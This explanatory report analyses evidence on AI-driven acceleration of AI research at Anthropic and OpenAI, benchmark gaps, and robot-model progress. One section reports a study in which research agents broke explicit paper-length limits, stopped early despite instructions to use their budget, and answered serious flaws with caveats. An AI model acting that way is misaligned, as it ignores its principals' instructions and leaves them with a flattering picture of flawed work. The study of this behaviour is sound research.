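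AI can also speed up research without creating a self-sustaining loop. If people did the research in the earlier laboratory with *r* at 0.5, and new AI tools doubled its output from 10 units a month to 20, the next 100 units would take five months instead of ten. If the tools then stayed the same, the following 200 units would take ten months and the 400 after that would take twenty. So we can't tell from a measured doubling in the pace of research whether *r* is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues examined that threshold in a September 2026 paper and found that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

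### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

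Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access. According to METR's list, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the shared material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute records, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and employee surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

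The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Bot Mutiny and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report that other choices of data and method give different results. Anthropic had published its own estimate with Claude Haiku 5.5, leaving out the newest unreleased models.

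| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate, published with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR combined these figures with its other evidence and concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The result surprised many specialists. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

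### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this number very uncertain. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI's share seems to have grown over the year, since METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

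METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, was not the cause. Interviews and surveys also fit the view that AI has doubled the pace, though they are hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

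METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity differs from the pace of a whole company. Both figures can be right. Suppose AI makes staff 12 times as fast at half of the work needed to improve a model, and the other half takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the old time, so progress is only 1.85 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could at most double the pace until it took over some of the other half.

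The feedback loop therefore depends mainly on how much of the remaining work AI takes over. Staff told METR that AI still helps mainly as an assistant. Bot Mutiny reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

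### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR submitted about 100 pages. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it might still not reach the same conclusion.

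Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That is a sensible reason if the acceleration is real. But outsiders must still rely on METR's judgment for the 80% estimate and the claim about bottlenecks, the two findings that matter most for predicting whether the loop will strengthen.

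METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome too. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Evidence of fast progress might therefore have been welcome, but Anthropic's chief executive had just called for slower progress, and METR's findings were awkward for him.

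METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

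### Other explanations

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano replied to the study by pointing to rising spending and other inputs. METR confidently rules out only faster growth in training compute. A company can also hire more researchers, buy more training data or run more experiments, and Anthropic had the money to do so. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

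Revenue creates a separate feedback loop. Better models bring in more money, which pays for the inputs to better models, even if people do all the research. This loop depends on customers and investors, so it could weaken for reasons unrelated to AI's research ability. The objection is strongest for late 2025, because METR itself gives other causes a large role in that period. It is harder to assess for October 2026, because Anthropic redacted the evidence that would help separate the causes.

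Naam argues instead that Anthropic was catching up, as he had already argued about Mythos Preview in the spring. A company that starts six months behind a steadily advancing frontier and draws level within a year makes 18 months of progress in 12, or 1.5 times the normal pace, even though the frontier has not sped up. Catching up would explain the whole 1.9-fold acceleration only if Anthropic had gained about 11 months on its rivals.

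METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times, from models of all developers, fits the idea that catching up explains part of the difference. METR suggests the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If Anthropic had really been improving 20% faster than its old scores indicate, for example, the main estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. AI could also have helped Anthropic to catch up, so Naam's explanation is compatible with a large contribution from AI. It mainly weakens the case for applying the twofold figure to the whole industry.

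METR cautions that the index favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and many of its benchmarks are close to saturation. Progress may have accelerated less on tasks that require judgment, which make up much of AI research. If choosing what to study remains slow, faster coding will eventually stop speeding up AI research as a whole.

### A jump or a change of slope?

Anthropic's public models alone could support either a single jump or a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz is sceptical that the models took one step up with Mythos and otherwise improved at the old rate, but calls this a valid reading. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026, and the later trend is clearly steeper when their scores are included. METR's finding is therefore best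 described as a change of slope at one company.

The accumulated gain is still large. After a year at 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would be about 11 months ahead of its old trend. At 1.4 times, it would be about five months ahead. The 11-month lead is close to the one-year threshold suggested earlier for a jump in AI, but the gain came from several models combined. The public Epoch index showed no second bend by September.

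Results through October 2027 should help show what kind of change this was. If Mythos was a one-time jump, Anthropic should make about another year's worth of progress at its old rate. If its rate of progress has permanently increased, it should again make about 1.9 years' worth. A self-sustaining loop would produce more than that, but so would a further rise in spending, and distinguishing the two causes would require the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

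## Do the measured gains carry over to real work?

Progress on tests has carried over to real work, but agents are much less reliable at real work. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled to 46%. Yet forecasts based on METR's time horizons suggest that such agents should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person most of a working day.

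### What a test leaves out

One of METR's tasks is to write a faster version of a program that tests trading rules on past prices. The new version has to run on graphics chips and do everything the old one did. Lee reports that this takes a programmer about eight hours. The task is self-contained, the instructions define success, and a program can score the result.

At a real trading firm, someone would first have to notice that the program was slow and decide that fixing it was worth a day's work. Another team's reports might depend on an undocumented quirk in how the old version rounded prices. If the faster version changed the rounding, the firm might discover the mistake only weeks later, after a bad trade.

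All three differences make the test easier than real work. An agent that has all the information it needs doesn't have to find out what colleagues know, and one with clear instructions is unlikely to solve the wrong problem. Quick checks let it notice and fix its mistakes.

### What OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how well coding agents do on tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded, but METR pays people to attempt most of its tasks. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed much of the work that is hardest to judge.

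A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of 18 November, gives these success rates:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that the agents finished these tasks without anyone stepping in. That is a strict standard, since the September report found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

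Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI's November report with two more from the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Work given to agents | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
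| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The low rates for programming are surprising, because test scores have improved most in programming. Inference code has to work with many other systems, and some mistakes may appear only under heavy use, so it may be more like the trading firm's program than METR's version of that program. Task length could also explain part of the spread, if checking on a training run usually takes less time than writing inference code.

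An agent with a success rate below 50% can still save time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and she does it herself whenever the agent fails. At 46% success, the agent saves her an average of 83 minutes of work, so delegating saves time overall if she can explain the task and check the result in less than that. At March's rate of 23%, she would have had to do both in less than 41 minutes.

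Checking can be slow, however. TechRadar reports that finished-looking work may contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Even in mathematics, where computers can verify some proofs, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after publishing a large collection of AI-written results in October. According to The Rundown AI, a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

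In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, so the answer is weak evidence of how much the agents speed up research. But it suggests that the agents are still of some use despite failing at half of the longer tasks.

### A gap of 33 times

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of real tasks AI can complete. He compares the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. For OpenAI's internal work, he arrives at 16 minutes after raising the reported figure to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. For Google, he gives about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its announcement of Gemini 4 Argon, which covers only a single period.

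He then estimates what the benchmarks would predict, using the rule of thumb that converts Epoch index scores into METR's 80% horizons. The prediction is about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its figure, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times its figure. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

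Part of the gap comes from extrapolating METR's measurements to models it had not tested. The highest 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's internal figure and 27 times Google's. Newer models are probably better than Mythos Preview, so the true gap may be larger, but the exact multiples of 33 and 41 depend on the rule of thumb.

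The two sides may also be counting different people's time, since METR measures newcomers, who may take up to ten times as long as specialists. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take one of METR's newcomers more than two and a half hours. Naam acknowledges this difference and points out that his gaps are larger than tenfold. Dividing them by ten would still leave gaps of 3.3 times for OpenAI and 4.1 times for Google.

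At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about 18 months, and a constant 3.3-fold gap by about six months. Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more, because a growing gap would keep lengthening the delay.

### Why the 80% figure hardly moved

OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks at least doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with Naam's account of slow progress. But a model can improve a lot on long tasks without its 80% horizon growing much.

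We can estimate a rough horizon at any success rate by drawing METR's S-shaped curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month. We treat the tasks in the two ranges as lasting 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
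| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The same four percentages imply that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon was on course to take about 19 months to double. Agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. On a flatter curve, tasks have to be shortened further to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, so the 80% horizon barely grew.

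These horizons are approximate. Each curve is based on two broad categories, and the 80% horizons extend it to tasks less than a tenth as long as those in the lower category. The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes only by chance, because he adjusted the reported figure upwards and this calculation does not. His unadjusted figure was therefore below 16 minutes, which suggests that agents fail on short tasks even more often than the curve predicts.

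The calculation supports Naam's claim that the gap is widening, but the size of the increase depends on the success rate. In seven months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months becomes 3.8 times as long. The gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's work would have roughly tripled at 80% success and grown by about half at 50%. If the benchmark horizon doubled every four and a half months, which is also consistent with METR's data, the gap at 50% would have grown by about a tenth.

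So Naam is right that agents have become dependable on real tasks much more slowly than the benchmark trend suggests. His broader claim that improvement is "much, much slower than forecast" does not fit the longer tasks nearly as well. The 80% figure matters more to someone who has to trust an agent's work without checking it, and the 50% figure matters more to someone who can easily check the work and discard the failures.

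### How much do unclear requests matter?

Some requests would fail no matter how capable the agent was. A researcher might ask for a file that no longer exists, or describe a bug so vaguely that nobody could find it. Such requests lower the success rate on short tasks as well as long ones, so they can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If one request in five is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time.

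The next table recalculates the October horizons after removing a fixed share of impossible requests from both groups of tasks.

| Share of requests that nobody could complete | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours 1 minute | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4 hours 8 minutes | 44 minutes |

Impossible requests could therefore make an agent's measured 80% horizon less than half its true length, but they cannot plausibly explain the whole gap. For the benchmark prediction of about nine hours to be right, agents would have to complete more than 80% of feasible four-to-eight-hour tasks. They completed 35% of all such tasks, so at least 56% of the requests would have to be impossible. OpenAI's researchers would probably not pay for agents if that many of their requests were impossible.

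Changes in what researchers ask agents to do could also hide progress. Suppose that in March, 80% of short requests are routine and the rest are hard. Agents complete 90% of the routine requests and 20% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 76%. By October, they complete 95% of routine requests and 40% of hard ones, but researchers now ask for equal numbers of each. The overall rate falls to 67.5%, although the agents have improved at both.

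The bias can also run in the other direction. The Rundown AI notes that researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would raise success rates even if the models stayed the same. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and more ambitious work, but we can't tell from this whether tasks within each length category became harder. OpenAI could check by giving the requests from March to the agents it had in October.

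Researchers also step in when they see an agent going wrong, whereas METR lets it continue. Some of those agents might have recovered if left alone. This would make OpenAI's rates look worse than METR's even for identical work. The effect would be larger on long tasks, where researchers have more time to step in.

### Tasks that need judgment

Better performance on delegated tasks can speed up a laboratory only so much if people still have to decide what to delegate. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. The Rundown AI reports that by November, researchers credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important ideas for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra.

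Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings used in that estimate. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, so a model could lead a piece of research and still depend on someone else to judge whether it was worth doing.

METR tested judgment more directly in its November update. It had models invent new ways of evaluating AI systems and score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did.

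The evaluation design results still show improvement. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. These ratings are consistent with the lack of useful proposals only if METR's bar was lower than practical usefulness. The ratings also don't measure how much the models improved, so they can't show whether judgment is improving faster or slower than programming.

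METR (2026) had already used both kinds of test on Opus 5.5 in September, before its release. One task was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where a timer can measure the improvement. Another used conceptual arguments that people had rated. The timed task is fairly easy to make harder, but harder arguments need more skilled raters, who may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

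### Two rejected papers

In the most realistic of these tests, agents had to do a whole research project. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies based on unpublished AI papers. The original authors wrote down their main research questions, and agents tried to answer them. Because the papers were not public, the agents could not have found the answers online or seen them in training.

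The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. They could do the engineering, since they ran the experiments and wrote the papers themselves, but the original authors reviewed both papers and clearly rejected them. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on more than a hundred hours the team spent studying the agents' records. It reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own AI reviewers found serious problems, the agents added caveats to the papers instead of trying something new.

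Some failures look easier to fix. The agents spent less than half of their model budget and finished hours early, although they could track their spending and had been told to use the money. They also broke explicit limits on paper length. A better harness might enforce such rules, but it could not by itself determine which abandoned idea deserved another attempt.

Weaknesses in the method make the rejections less conclusive. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the questions. The agents also had six days for work that had taken the reviewers months, and no human researchers attempted the same questions under the same conditions. Lack of time probably wasn't the main problem, though, since the agents stopped early.

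Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and stronger models have come out since July. But the records still show where the projects went wrong. A test that supplied the research question, the method and a program to score the result would have measured the part of the research these agents could already do, and missed the decisions that led the reviewers to reject their work.

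## How do robot models work, and how fast are they improving?

A robot can choose the right next step and still fail because its grip slips. Since 2023, robot models have gone from moving a drinks can across a counter to completing tasks that last several minutes, and Google reports that one of them sorted car parts with 96% success. Most of the evidence comes from developers testing their own models, and the tasks change from one release to the next. This evidence shows that the models have improved, but it does not give a growth rate comparable to METR's.

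### From a picture to a movement

Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, was the first vision-language-action model. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, describes how it moved a can of Coca-Cola towards a photograph of Taylor Swift:

1. The robot's camera takes a picture.
2. The model receives the picture and a question about what the robot should do next to move the can to Taylor Swift.
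3. The model outputs a row of numbers. In Lee's example, 128, 91 and 241 give a target position for the gripper, 5, 101 and 127 give its angle, and 217 sets how far it opens.
4. The arm moves a few inches towards the target.
5. The camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

A task like this can take dozens of cycles. Repeating the cycle also lets the robot correct itself, because the next picture will show if the can has slid away.

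Google built RT-2 by taking PaLM-E, a language model that could already interpret images, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. People made the recordings by steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks in three test kitchens over 17 months. RT-2 could move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, even though she appeared in none of the recordings. It had learned to recognize her from internet data, and it combined that with the can-moving skill it had learned from the recordings.

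RT-2 chose each number much as a language model chooses a word. Many newer models instead generate a short sequence of movements all at once, often by a method called flow matching. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026), a study led by NVIDIA, lists π0 among the models that work this way. The company Physical Intelligence released π0 in 2024.

In flow matching, the training software mixes the correct movement *A* with random noise *ε*:

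*A*_τ = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

When *τ* is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when *τ* is 1 it is the correct movement. The model receives the mixture, the camera image and the instruction, and learns to estimate *A* − *ε*, the change that would turn the noise into the movement. To control a robot, it starts from fresh noise and adds the estimated change in small steps.

Suppose the correct movement is 6 cm to the right and the noise is 2 cm to the left, or −2. If the model perfectly estimates the 8 cm change needed and adds it in four equal steps, the planned movement goes from −2 to 0, 2, 4 and then 6 cm. The arm moves only after this calculation is finished. A real model does the same for every joint and every movement in the sequence at once.

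This method works better when several movements would succeed. A robot can reach past a cup on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths would knock the cup over. Different starting noise can lead the model to one path or the other.

### A planner above the action model

Before RT-2, PaLM-E could only write commands such as "move the blue block to the left", and a second, smaller model turned them into movements. RT-2 produced the movements itself. Google has since returned to using two models, both of them capable.

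The upper level is an embodied-reasoning model, which is a language model trained to understand physical spaces. It analyzes the request and the room, divides the job into steps, and passes them one at a time to the lower level, a vision-language-action model that moves the robot. The upper level then checks whether each step has worked. Live Science's *Robots receive major intelligence boost thanks to Google DeepMind's 'thinking AI'* compares the pair to a supervisor and a worker.

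Google used this design in Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025. In one demonstration, a researcher asked a robot to sort objects according to her local recycling rules. The upper model identified her location as San Francisco and found the rules online. The robot then sorted the objects into compost, recycling and rubbish, without the action model needing the rules.

The lower-level action model also does some of the planning, since it can split a long instruction into shorter segments that the robot can carry out (Google DeepMind, 2025).

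### Where each failure starts

In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) gives the example of a humanoid, Apollo 2, that has to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

This task could go wrong in planning, movement or progress tracking. Planning fails if the upper model sends the robot to the shelf before it has the can, or picks the wrong bin. Movement fails if the robot reaches for the right bin but drops the can. Progress tracking fails if the can falls on the floor and the upper model still marks the job as done. Better fingers or a better initial plan would not fix that last mistake.

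Google's own tests of Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, show how often short movements failed. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives these success rates:

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Take an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
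| Apollo, Sharpa hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Apollo, Sharpa hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo, Sharpa hands | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo, Sharpa hands | Close a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo, Sharpa hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Franka Duo arms, simple grippers | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |
| Franka Duo arms, simple grippers | Sort tools into a kit | 78.9% |
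| Franka Duo arms, simple grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |

Even with a perfect plan, a robot with these abilities would struggle with housework. With one attempt at each step, it would manage to use a dustpan and then close the rubbish bag about 14% of the time (0.32 × 0.44). Allowing one retry of each step would raise that to 37%, provided failed first attempts did no damage and the upper model detected them.

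Parada says that the upper model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can correct itself when a step fails, and he calls its progress tracking "a step change". Innovation Post reports that when the model has to place a task's progress in one of five bands, such as 40–60% complete, it is right 57.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model is better at recognising when an action should stop, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A robot with this planner could therefore release an object at the right moment but still misjudge how much of the job remains.

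### From RT-2 to Gemini Robotics 2

| Date | Model | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | RT-2 | One model turns images and instructions directly into movements |
| 2024 | π0 | Flow matching, which generates continuous movements |
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics | Simple requests, such as putting a banana in a basket |
| September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | An upper model that plans tasks of several steps |
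| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2 | Control of a whole humanoid body, and tasks lasting several minutes |
| November 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Finer handling of tools and soft objects, and a trial on working production lines |

Lee compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could do many tasks without special training for each. Google's previous robot model, RT-1, had 35 million parameters, while the RT-2 models had billions. RT-2 was clearly a new method, and it gave robots a wider range of abilities, such as handling unfamiliar objects and working in unfamiliar kitchens. These examples don't show how large the improvement was, which would require success rates for both models on the same tasks.

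Later models also adapted to new robot bodies with little extra data. Parada reports that Google's smallest version of Gemini Robotics 2 can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Comparing this figure with RT-2's 130,000 recordings would overstate progress, because the newer model has already had extensive robot training before it sees the new body. Still, the result suggests that developers no longer have to start again for every machine.

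Speed has improved less, and Parada acknowledges that Google's robots still need to move faster. Some robots also have to wait for commands from a model running elsewhere. RT-2 was too large to run on a robot, so Google ran it in a data centre. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that the November model still runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay.

### Sorting parts at Mercedes-Benz

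Google announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026 and tested it on more than 200 tasks. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) lists serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette among the tasks. In Google's own tests, success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier versions, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

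The percentages don't show how reliable the model is. If they are relative increases, "100% higher" means the success rate doubled, which could be a rise from 10% to 20% or from 50% to 100%. A 30% increase is possible only from a rate of 77% or less, so it can't apply to a task like unscrewing a light bulb, at which Gemini Robotics 2 already succeeded 92% of the time. The range must therefore leave out some tasks, describe averages over groups of tasks, or use an older model as the baseline. UA.News says the comparison is with the previous version, while IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, a Chinese news report, refers only to previous baselines.

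In the factory trial, which Google describes as a pilot, Apollo 2 worked on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets from boxes of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car on the line required. According to IT之家, the embodied-reasoning model tracked progress while the action model controlled the arms and hands. Google reports a 96% success rate.

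The practical meaning of the 96% success rate depends on whether it counts brackets or trays. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, it gets through 17 brackets without an error only about half the time (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50), and through 50 brackets 13% of the time. If 96% is instead the share of complete trays, and each tray holds 17 brackets, the robot must place each bracket correctly about 99.8% of the time. Infobae and IT之家 report only an overall rate, which fits either reading. The robot also fixed gaps in the trays by itself, so it may have repaired some mistakes before anyone counted them.

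Active production lines are a better test of robot models than laboratories. Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, the maker of the Apollo robot, said the models improved a lot in a few weeks of additional training and then lost very little performance when they moved to the factory, according to Infobae. He has an interest in saying so. His customer Mercedes-Benz isn't neutral either, since it has invested more than £85 million in Apptronik, according to Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz is starting to use AI robots to make its cars*.

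The 96% and the 78.9% that Gemini Robotics 2 achieved when sorting tools came from tests with different robots, objects and preparation, so the gap doesn't show that errors fell fivefold in little more than three months. According to UA.News, Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, said that developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many tasks. The factory trial tested accuracy on one repetitive task, so it is weak evidence of how well the same model would handle the dishwashers in fifty unfamiliar homes.

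Even on repetitive work, the last few errors may be the hardest to remove. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult.

### Does a longer memory help?

Most robot models use only the current camera image or a few recent ones, so they can confuse two stages of a job that look alike. For example, a robot that can't remember whether it has tightened a screw may skip the step or repeat it.

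Jiang and colleagues gave a robot model a memory of 8,000 time steps, or more than four minutes. They added a small network whose connection strengths change while the robot works. If *W* stands for those strengths, the software updates them after each observation:

*W*_new = *W*_old − *η* × (gradient of the memory error)

The gradient shows which changes would reduce the network's error in storing the new observation, and *η* sets the size of each change. The network stays the same size however long the task lasts, so the robot does not slow down as its history grows. The network starts each attempt from the same initial strengths, so it does not carry experience from one attempt to the next.

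The researchers tested the model, called RoboTTT, on three assembly tasks. They compared it with NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the model it builds on, and with GDN, a version that uses a simpler kind of memory. The table shows the number of attempts in which the robot completed the whole task.

| Model | Toy car (about 2 minutes) | Electric circuit (about 1 minute) | Ten-stage machine (about 5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
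| GR00T, current image only | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GR00T, one earlier image added | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GDN | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| RoboTTT | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 10 |

When the drill missed a screw on the toy car, RoboTTT raised the arm, lined it up again and tried again. The other models went on to the next stage as if the screw were in place. Much of their trouble therefore came from losing track of the task, although RoboTTT also moved more precisely.

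Two successes in ten attempts are not enough data to measure reliability on the longest task. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, and with more attempts the other models might sometimes succeed too. If the true rate is 20% and the ten stages are equally hard, the robot completes each stage about 85% of the time.

The evidence on scale is more useful for forecasting. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of the model on sequences of different lengths, from a few seconds to more than four minutes, and scored how much of each task they completed. The average score rose steadily, from 43.9% with 1,000 time steps to 71.5% with 8,000, and showed no sign of levelling off. Training on longer sequences also takes more computation, which might explain part of the gain. It can't explain all of it, because GDN did not improve when the researchers lengthened its training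 sequences in the same way.

Training on mistakes helped as well. People stepped in when a robot went wrong, and the researchers trained the models on these corrections. The corrections alone improved RoboTTT and GDN by an average of 13%. Including the mistake that led to each correction raised the improvement to 33%. Most of the extra gain came from recovering after errors, which matters more as tasks get longer.

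### Can developers predict the gains from scale?

The Meta study *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) looked for a scaling law in a different kind of robot model. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model will improve with more computing power.

RoboJEPA is a world model, which predicts what the robot will see after it makes a given movement. To plan, the software gives the model a picture of the finished result, such as a block in a bowl. The software tries many sequences of movements inside the model and keeps those whose predicted outcomes come closest to the picture. It then generates similar sequences and compares them again. A vision-language-action model proposes movements directly, whereas a world model lets the software compare the likely results of different movements first.

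The researchers trained versions with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, using 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Their prediction error *L* followed the formula

*L*(*C*) = *A* × *C*^(*α* − *γ* ln *C*) + *E*

*C* is the computing power used in training, and *E* is the error that more computing power cannot remove. The researchers estimate *A*, *α*, *γ* and *E* from the data. If *γ* were zero, the reducible part of the error would form a straight line on logarithmic axes. The *γ* term allows the line to bend. Zholus and colleagues report that the formula also predicted the quality of models much larger than those used to fit it, which is a much stronger test than matching past results.

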